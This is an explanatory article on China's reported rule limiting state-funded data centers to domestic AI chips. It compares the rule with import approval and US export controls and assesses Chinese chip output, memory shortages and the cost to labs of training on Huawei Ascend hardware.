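# Should China require domestic AI chips in state-funded data centers?

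## What the guidance requires and how it fits with import and export rules

Under Chinese government guidance that Reuters reported on 5 November 2025, a new data center that has received any state funds may use only AI chips made in China. The guidance steers customers away from American hardware, especially Nvidia's processors, which most Chinese developers still prefer. This requirement is often confused with China's import rules, which determine which foreign chips may enter the mainland regardless of who pays for them, and with US export rules, which determine which chips may go to Chinese users.

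An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on large amounts of data. It needs many chips working closely together for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model for users. It is easier to spread over slower or less reliable chips because each request is a small, separate job. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are widely used for training, and its B200 belongs to the newer and faster Blackwell line. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to stay within American limits on sales to China. Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative.

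### The guidance of November 2025

Reuters reported the guidance based on two unnamed sources. According to its story in The Jakarta Post, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), regulators had in the preceding weeks ordered state-funded data centers less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials decide case by case on projects that are further along.

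The guidance covers the H20, which was then the best chip Nvidia could lawfully sell to China. It also covers the H200 and B200, which US rules then barred Nvidia from selling to China but which Chinese buyers could easily find on the gray market. The ban on these two chips suggests that the regulators expected to find some in state-funded data centers.

State funding is enough to bring a private company's data center under the guidance. One of the suspended projects, in a northwestern province, belonged to a private technology company that had taken state funding and planned to install Nvidia chips. The project was put on hold before construction began.

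The government has not published the text of the guidance, and eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* noted at the time that there had been no public announcement. Reuters' sources did not say which body issued the order and did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. The reporting also does not define "state funds". A construction grant presumably counts, but it is unclear whether a loan from a state-owned bank or a discount on land does.

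These gaps matter because most Chinese data centers had received some state funding, and AI data center projects had drawn more than $100 billion of it since 2021, by Reuters' count of government tenders. Local governments had backed thousands of centers in a three-year building boom, so many that the state planner was surveying the sector for idle capacity, according to w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025). If the guidance applies nationwide and to every kind of support, it comes close to a ban on foreign chips in new Chinese data centers, except those that the big internet companies finance alone. A version limited to a few inland provinces would shift a much smaller share of orders. Reuters could not establish how many projects the guidance covered.

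### The steps that led to it

Beijing had restricted government purchases of foreign processors before. Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, described December 2023 procurement guidelines directing government departments to stop using computers and servers with foreign microprocessors. Beijing also barred the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure in 2023, and Micron later decided to leave the Chinese server market.

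The idea of a fixed domestic share for AI chips can be traced to Shanghai. SMM (2024) reported that in March 2024 the city's communications administration and 11 other departments set a target for Chinese chips to make up more than half of the computing chips in newly built AI computing centers by 2025. A year later, *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025), a policy paper from the city's economy and information commission, set a target of more than 70% "self-controlled" computing power by 2027. Chinese officials commonly use "self-controlled" to describe technology that foreigners cannot cut off.

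The evidence that the 50% share became national policy is weaker. It comes from the South China Morning Post, by way of PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than*, and rests on one adviser to the data center industry, who said in the summer of 2025 that Shanghai's quota had become mandatory nationwide. The same reporting said operators using both Nvidia and Huawei chips found it hard to make them work together, because Nvidia's run on its CUDA software and Huawei's on CANN. An all-domestic site avoids this problem, though nobody has shown that this is why officials moved from requiring 50% domestic chips to requiring 100%.

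Alongside the quotas, China ran a campaign on security grounds. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025, Associated Press) reports that on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. In its statement, given in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features and that unnamed US experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It offered no technical finding about a particular H20.

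Notices to companies followed within two weeks. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that they discouraged use of the H20 in general, and most strongly for government or national security work by state enterprises or private companies. In September the regulator told Alibaba and others to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also do AI work, and to cancel their orders. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several firms had planned to buy tens of thousands. Neither step depended on state funding, so both belong as much to the history of import approval as to that of the domestic-chip requirement.

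Local governments were meanwhile making domestic chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported on 4 November 2025, a day before the Reuters story, that local subsidies were cutting energy bills by up to half for some of the largest data centers. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) said the subsidies went to sites using domestic chips. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) attributed them to technology companies' complaints to regulators about higher costs, since most Chinese chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Tom's Hardware named the provinces as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia and gave a discounted price of about 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. All of these accounts rely on the one Financial Times article, so their agreement on the mechanism is not independent confirmation of it.

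### The measures of 2026

The policy became more public in 2026. On 22 May, Li Chao, a spokesperson for China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the commission was guiding more work toward getting Chinese AI models to run on Chinese chips. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a national engineering center for industrial security (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心), reported the remark.

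Four days later, two state-backed evaluation centers published the results of a security review that nine Chinese AI chips had passed. According to Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement*, this was the first time China had included AI chips in its "security and reliability" scheme, which feeds into government procurement. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) lists the makers as Huawei's HiSilicon, Alibaba's T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Li (2026) pointed out in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* that Kunlunxin and Cambricon, one of the largest Chinese suppliers, are missing. They did not necessarily fail. Companies choose whether to submit a chip, Tom's Hardware noted, and Cambricon had already joined Huawei on a separate state procurement list in December 2025. Buyers spending public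 money can use the lists to see which domestic chips are safe to order, which the November guidance did not specify.

The largest sum is in a plan that Bloomberg reported in June. The state planner and other agencies were drafting a proposal to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centers. The project would be mostly public, according to The Edge Singapore's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, and government bonds and state investment funds would supply most of the money. Spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent would be additional. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The talks were at an early stage, and Bloomberg's sources warned that details could change.

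Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, objected in *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that the sum was not new, because officials had projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when they launched guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025. Trivium also called the number small, at about $60 billion a year against the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were set to spend in 2026 alone. Both points are fair, but the American figure is private spending and the Chinese one excludes private firms, so the comparison overstates the gap between the two countries. Neither point addresses the 80% share, which matters more to a chipmaker than the total.

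The 80% share is looser than the November guidance, which allows only domestic chips, because it leaves up to a fifth of the technology open to foreign suppliers. If the guidance bound every state-funded data center, a state-funded national network would hardly need a lower figure. The 80% may count all equipment, in which case the chips could still be wholly Chinese. The drafters may also want an exception for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, or the guidance may never have applied everywhere. The reporting doesn't establish which explanation is right, so 100% is better treated as the upper end of a range when estimating guaranteed demand for Chinese chips.

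### Evidence on compliance

The best test so far of whether buyers follow the guidance is a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, published by AsiaOne as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). It found projects and equipment deals worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) built around Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800, the last a modified chip for China that Washington later restricted as well. The buyers included universities, regional computing centers and ventures backed by local governments. One site in Gansu expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, though Reuters could not tell whether they ever arrived. Gansu is one of the provinces said to offer half-price power for using Chinese chips.

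A local-government venture that plans a new data center around Nvidia chips looks like a clear breach of the guidance, though the documents do not quite prove it. The total mixes plans, signed contracts and finished installations, and it includes buildings and power systems as well as chips. Some of the projects may have been more than 30% complete in November 2025 and so open to case-by-case approval, and some may have had no public money. The total is also only about 3% of the $100 billion in state funding that Reuters had counted since 2021. The findings are equally consistent with a rule that most state-funded projects follow and some ignore, and with a rule that applies only in certain provinces.

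Market data support this. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34% of AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put its share at zero the year before. AsiaOne cautions that the two figures measure different things. Bloomberg reported on 9 June that H200 shipments had not begun, so licensed H200s can account for little of the 34%. Chinese buyers were therefore getting large numbers of foreign chips by other routes or in other models. IDC's estimate does not separate state-funded sites from private ones, so it is weak evidence of whether the guidance is being followed.

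### Three controls compared

| Control | Who decides | What it covers | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic-chip requirement | Chinese regulators, not publicly identified | AI chips in new data centers with any state funding | Owners of those projects, including private companies |
| Import approval | Beijing, case by case | Foreign AI chips entering mainland China | Any company, public or private |
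| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Advanced chips, chipmaking tools and, since 19 November 2026, large-scale overseas rental | Sellers, shippers and data center operators worldwide that handle the controlled goods |

Nvidia needs an American licence to sell an H200 to a Chinese company, and the company needs Beijing's permission to bring it into the mainland. Even if both are granted, the guidance may still bar the chip from a data center that has taken state money. A data center that Alibaba pays for by itself faces only the licence and the import permission. Relaxing one control therefore does not help if another still blocks the chip, as happened with the H200 in 2026.

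### Import approval and the H200

The US barred Nvidia from selling its H200 chip to China until late 2025, when President Trump allowed sales to approved Chinese customers. China soon restricted purchases itself, and Global Trade Alert (2025) dates the reported limits to 14 January 2026. By May the US had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had been delivered.

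In July, according to The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, added that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

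By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If the allowance of 100,000 per firm is right, the ten approved firms could buy up to a million H200s under American rules. Beijing was prepared to admit less than a fifth of that, and had let in far fewer. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips lawfully stored there have already passed the US control but still lack Beijing's approval.

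The shortage has raised prices. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to a Reuters source. Beijing's resistance is selective. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US rules.

This policy makes more sense when training and inference are considered separately. Chinese chips have yet to match the H200 for training, so a total ban on the H200 would hurt the leading labs most. Beijing instead admits a limited number for training and reserves inference, the larger and easier part of the market, for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. The November guidance, as reported, requires state-funded centers to use Chinese chips for both.

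### Export controls and overseas rental

Since October 2022, the American controls have restricted both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment limits are one reason Chinese factories struggle to produce enough chips. Washington has since tightened the limits on chips, for example by restricting the H800, and at times relaxed them. In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted a policy of reviewing H200 licences individually for eligible Chinese customers, with conditions, and paired it with a 25% tariff on the chips.

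None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad and using them over the network. Renting them needs no import approval because the chips never enter China, and the domestic-chip requirement does not cover it either. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the rule could delay new models at Chinese labs.

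Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the terms. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold works out at roughly 750 H100s:

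$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

The threshold is low by industry standards. Several Chinese firms each obtained 10,000 H200s in China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory, so each firm's chips would exceed the threshold about thirteen times over. Operators cannot easily stay under it by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings, because the rule adds up sites that share work over a network. The rule also covers changes of use, such as when an operator in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese lab.

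Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule separately requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. Parts of the rule may still change, as the department is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

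## How guaranteed orders could build a Chinese chip industry, and what limits its output

Chinese buyers who are free to choose mostly buy Nvidia chips, which makes it harder for domestic chipmakers to improve. A chipmaker with few customers earns little to spend on its next design and has few programmers finding faults in its software, so the next buyer chooses Nvidia as well. Supporters of the domestic-chip requirement want state-funded data centers to buy Chinese chips despite their faults. They expect the sales to pay for better designs and more factory capacity, and the larger number of users to improve the software.

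### Revenue, capacity and software

Chinese chipmakers already have substantial sales. Huawei projects about $12 billion in processor revenue for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. A reserved market makes future sales more certain. A memory plant or chip production line takes years to build and pay off, and an investor who expects Washington to let Nvidia sell in China again next year will hesitate to finance a rival. Barring public buyers from switching back to Nvidia reduces that risk.

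Software is the slower part of the plan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, attributes much of the lead of CUDA, Nvidia's software, to a feedback loop in which leading AI companies push the chips to their limits and find where programs stall, and Nvidia then fixes the software and adjusts the next chip. Chinese labs could do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA.

This appears to have begun. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that customers had raised many problems with Ascend chips after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its models openly. According to Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei responded by promising to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of that year. Unlike Huawei's earlier chips, the Ascend 950 also supports the programming model that CUDA uses. But Epoch AI still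 judges CANN to be years behind CUDA, and finds that Chinese labs choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

That preference is the reason to require domestic chips, but requiring their purchase does not ensure that they are used. Demanding users provided the feedback that improved CUDA, and a regional computing center with few customers supplies little of it. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, China's leading foundry, has warned that the rush to build could leave data centers idle, and compared it to building highways ahead of the traffic. Huawei still earns revenue from the chips in an idle center, but it gets no user feedback there about faults in its CANN software.

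The regulators have not published a text, so the argument is easiest to find in statements by Huawei's leaders, who would profit from the policy. Ren Zhengfei, the company's founder, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese firms aiming for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises readers to take the prediction seriously. Xu argues more modestly that mainland China will trail in chip manufacturing for "a relatively long time", so a lasting supply of computing power has to rely on the manufacturing processes available to it.

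### Security of supply

Huawei's history is the main evidence that foreign supply can stop. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology, including chips, as CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* recounts. Huawei turned to domestic suppliers, and in September 2023 it announced the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Brookings' *Ball game's over* treats the phone as proof that Huawei had recovered. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that export controls persuaded Chinese officials and firms that self-sufficiency was "no longer optional".

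China can keep buying some foreign chips while it works toward self-sufficiency. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's strategy as keeping access to advanced American chips while strengthening Chinese design and manufacturing. The limited import approvals for the H200 fit that description. The domestic-chip requirement protects Chinese makers' market share while the imports continue.

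Officials' security fears about foreign chips, such as the internet regulator's complaint about the H20, are a separate argument. Even without proof of a backdoor, a buyer can prefer a chip whose maker answers to Beijing, particularly for government work.

Chips sold by Chinese companies can contain foreign components. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. A data center full of 910Cs would satisfy a rule that required only Chinese brands, but it would still depend on foreign factories for replacements.

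### The problem of captive buyers

Economists commonly object that protected industries have little reason to improve because their customers cannot leave. If state-funded data centers have to buy Chinese chips regardless of quality, Huawei can sell them mediocre ones.

The usual reply is that several Chinese makers compete for the orders, and spending plans for 2027 give this some support. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Tencent buying mainly from Huawei and perhaps increasing its orders from Enflame, Alibaba turning to its own T-Head unit, and ByteDance combining its own designs with chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

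This rivalry is real but more limited than the number of companies suggests. Tencent has invested in Enflame and Alibaba owns T-Head, so some of the buying is from a company the buyer owns or has invested in. Tencent and Alibaba are also private companies spending their own money, and a local government's computing center may put less pressure on its suppliers. Shortages weaken competition too. The same Reuters sources said that domestic production could not keep pace with demand, and a customer has little power over a poor supplier when the better ones have sold out.

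### From design to finished chip

Making an AI chip takes four stages. Engineers design the circuits, a foundry prints them on silicon wafers, a memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging firm joins the processor and memory into one unit. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data much faster than ordinary memory can.

**Design.** Huawei designs the Ascend series through its HiSilicon unit, and Cambricon designs its own Siyuan chips. Cambricon's 590 has about 80% of the rated performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Huawei is further ahead and is releasing new models quickly. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up. The shortage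 therefore comes mainly from manufacturing.

Huawei and Cambricon both rely on the foundry SMIC, whose 7-nanometer lines run at more than 93% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It prints the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, so each machine finishes fewer wafers and each pass adds a chance of error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

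Errors penalize large chips most, because one defect can ruin a whole die, the single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (the yield, $Y$) drops exponentially with the die's area $A$, where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% good dies for a phone chip of 137 square millimeters yields only 12% for a chip of 800. At the same defect rate, about 18% of dies would be good at 665 square millimeters, the size of each of the 910C's two dies, and 35% at 400, the size of each die in the newer Ascend 950. These percentages are only illustrative because the 70% is an assumption, but the higher yield of smaller dies explains why Huawei would accept them even though each chip can then do less arithmetic.

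TSMC used to relieve some of the pressure on SMIC. It made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls. Some other Chinese designers lawfully used its 7-nanometer process until November 2026, because TSMC could examine a design and establish that it fell below the American limits. The rules of 19 November ended that procedure for the affected customers. TSMC has since halted their orders at 16 nanometers and below unless they obtain a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). They can still use its 28- and 40-nanometer lines, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging, which rules out a competitive AI processor. Designers who lose TSMC will presumably turn to SMIC, where they will compete with Huawei and Cambricon for the same wafers.

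High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the tightest limit on output in 2026. In December 2024, Washington restricted HBM sales to China by the market leaders, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Chinese companies had by then stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. The domestic replacements are CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, and the much smaller XMC.

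Chinese memory makers' progress on HBM is hard to establish. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei has enough Chinese HBM for about 240,000 chips in 2026. But in late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the source. If Downing is right, the 240,000 figure may be too high, or some of the memory may come from elsewhere.

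Rising chip prices confirm the memory shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei quoted more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller makers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts. The 950DT now costs nearly as much as Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI assumes costs $40,000 and which has almost seven times the 950DT's peak arithmetic speed. While memory is this scarce, additional orders raise prices more than output.

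China is stronger in packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls don't cover many of the tools needed. Epoch AI does not say which of them packages chips for Huawei or Cambricon. Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging, because the company intends to double performance with each of its next two chip generations while SMIC's process barely improves. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, which means a single fault can waste a more expensive unit.

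### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. The most cited come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), which argues for keeping the export controls and also collects earlier figures. Epoch AI estimates output for 2026 by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support.

| Source of estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
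| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all Chinese makers) | none | Official statement of June 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | none | Enough dies for more chips, but too little HBM |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Top of the public estimates, then assumed growth |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the median case |
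| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | For 2026, a model of each memory source |
| Tom's Hardware | 812,000 | none | Reported shipments |

The Council called its high estimate for 2025 aggressive, yet later counts match it. Most forecasters had underestimated Huawei's output by half or more. They could be underestimating it again, but Huawei reached its 2025 output using stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts, and the stockpile is nearly gone.

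Epoch AI's total for 2026 also includes few chips suited to demanding work. Half are 950PRs, which don't use HBM. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with foreign memory. Only 320,000 are 950DTs, the version for training, and Epoch AI estimates, using a method it calls highly speculative, that a quarter of those depend on smuggled HBM.

Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei. It hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and the Council calculated that this many Cambricon 590s would have 12% of the computing power in the high estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

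Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by market share. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46%, as Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23%, leaving foreign suppliers with 21%. TrendForce's published figures do not separate Huawei from Cambricon. The foreign share is also hard to reconcile with IDC's estimate that Nvidia alone supplied 34% of accelerators in the first half of the year, though the two firms may define the market differently.

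Chinese chipmakers' share of sales is a poor measure of whether supply is adequate. If Beijing barred all foreign chips, that share would reach 100% even if Chinese factories did not increase their output.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. The paper cites these figures from the Council's article, whose text gives rounded values of about 5% and 2%.

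Those percentages come from the Council's high case, which assumes 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. They measure computing power, and Huawei's share falls even as its chip count grows fivefold because the Council expects Nvidia to sell more chips and much faster ones. In the median case, Huawei's share falls from below 3% to 1%. Del Sozzo and colleagues present the percentages without mentioning that they come from the high case. Huawei did reach about 800,000 chips in 2025, so 5% is a fair estimate for that year, but the 2027 figure remains a scenario.

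Epoch AI's separate model gives a similar result, with Huawei producing just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, that figure could stay near 1% through 2028.

Tom's Hardware cites a more optimistic estimate, without naming its source, that domestic suppliers will meet about 76% of Chinese demand for AI chips by 2030. This estimate and the low percentages can both be true because it compares Chinese output with Chinese demand, while Nvidia sells to the whole world. Chinese demand is the better comparison for the domestic-chip requirement because SMIC and CXMT can fill China's state-funded data centers without matching Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, which is at least 13 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

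### What 600,000 H200s would replace

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong offer a concrete measure of the shortage. Huawei rates the Ascend 950DT at 1 petaFLOPS, or a thousand trillion operations a second, in the 8-bit format common in AI work, with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1.98 petaFLOPS in the same format and 4.8 terabytes a second. The number of 950DTs equal to 600,000 H200s is therefore

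$$600{,}000 \times \frac{1.98}{1} \approx 1.2\text{ million}$$

by arithmetic, and

$$600{,}000 \times \frac{4.8}{4} = 720{,}000$$

by memory bandwidth.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) that a memory shortage held Huawei's 2026 output of 950DT chips to some hundreds of thousands, and that an order from DeepSeek alone could take more than a year to fill. If Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 is right, Huawei would need almost four years at its 2026 pace to match the stockpile's arithmetic throughput, and a little over two to match its bandwidth.

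The bandwidth figure matters more for much of inference. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip reads the model's parameters from memory again for each token. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes, one pass takes 25 milliseconds on a 950DT and 21 on an H200. Faster arithmetic would not help, because the processor has to wait for data. Operators serve many users at once so that each pass produces more tokens, which makes arithmetic speed matter again. Arithmetic speed matters most while the model processes the user's prompt, because the chip can handle all the words together. Huawei built the 950PR, with its cheaper and slower memory, for that stage. In training, the H200's advantage is closer to two to one.

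These figures are ratings, and Huawei's chips tend to fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do. The Council cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C delivered 60% of an H100's performance, although its rated arithmetic speed is about 80% of the H100's.

### Which limits orders can remove

Money and customers can help most with software, chip design and packaging, where China has the engineers and can obtain many of the tools. They can also expand memory production, but slowly. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have ten times as much HBM capacity in 2030 as at the end of 2026.

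Guaranteed orders would not give SMIC access to the lithography machines that the United States and its allies withhold, and Epoch AI expects Chinese replacements only after 2030. This limit will matter more as memory becomes easier to get. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit by stacking layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

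At the end of 2026, Chinese chipmakers already had more orders than their factories could fill. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of that to domestic suppliers. During such a shortage, further state orders mostly determine which buyers get the chips. Guaranteed orders would matter more if Washington allowed Nvidia sales again and Beijing let the chips in. Private buyers could then return to Nvidia, while state-funded data centers would have to keep buying from Huawei and its domestic rivals.

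## What the requirement costs Chinese AI labs

Under the guidance, a lab that uses a new state-funded data center has to run its work on Chinese chips. This is now manageable for inference, and several labs serve their users on domestic hardware. Training is harder to move. A few Chinese companies have trained large models on domestic chips, but it took a lot of engineering work and hardware, and other leading labs still make great efforts to train on Nvidia chips.

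### Why training is harder to move than inference

An AI program does its arithmetic through kernels, short routines written for one type of chip. Nvidia's CUDA comes with tested kernels for almost every operation a model needs. A lab that moves to Ascend chips has to find replacements in Huawei's CANN or write its own, and then check that the new kernels give the same results as the old ones.

Running models on domestic chips takes work even for inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes a team serving two large models on 16 Ascend 910 cards. Both ran correctly only after the team had written twelve patches to the source code, switched off several features that speed up inference, and built outside systems to handle recurring device faults. The team considered the hardware capable and the engineering the main burden.

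Training also requires thousands of chips to synchronize their work. Each chip calculates part of how the parameters should change, and the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, one slow machine can stall the whole job. During inference, an operator can send a failed chip's requests to other chips, but a training run usually has to stop and restart from its last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes.

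A lab using Ascend chips is more likely than one using Nvidia chips to be the first to meet a problem, because Nvidia has far more customers who find and report faults. Nvidia's customers still run into some. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a Swiss project that had frequent restarts while training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, some of them due to an Nvidia driver. A fault in one of Nvidia's software libraries also made large jobs almost certain to crash at launch.

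### The record on Chinese chips

The table covers the main cases that companies or the press have made public. Utilization is the share of the chips' rated arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. For comparison, Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia H100s in 2024, though that model's simpler design is easier to run efficiently.

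| Case | Chips | Parameters | Outcome | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Ascend, number unknown | Unknown | No successful training run | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascends | 718 billion | Trained at 30.0% utilization | Huawei, the chipmaker |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, June 2026 | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 1.6 trillion | Post-trained, later at 34.22% utilization | A research team that included Huawei |
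| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | 50,000 Chinese chips | 1.6 trillion | Trained from scratch | Meituan, the developer |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | 100,000 Chinese chips | 300 billion | Serves users; training chips not stated | Zhipu, the developer |
| DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia site | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | None given | Planned, for inference only | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg |
| Xing4.1-Preview, December 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 285 billion | Trained from scratch | Chinese media; Huawei worked on the training |

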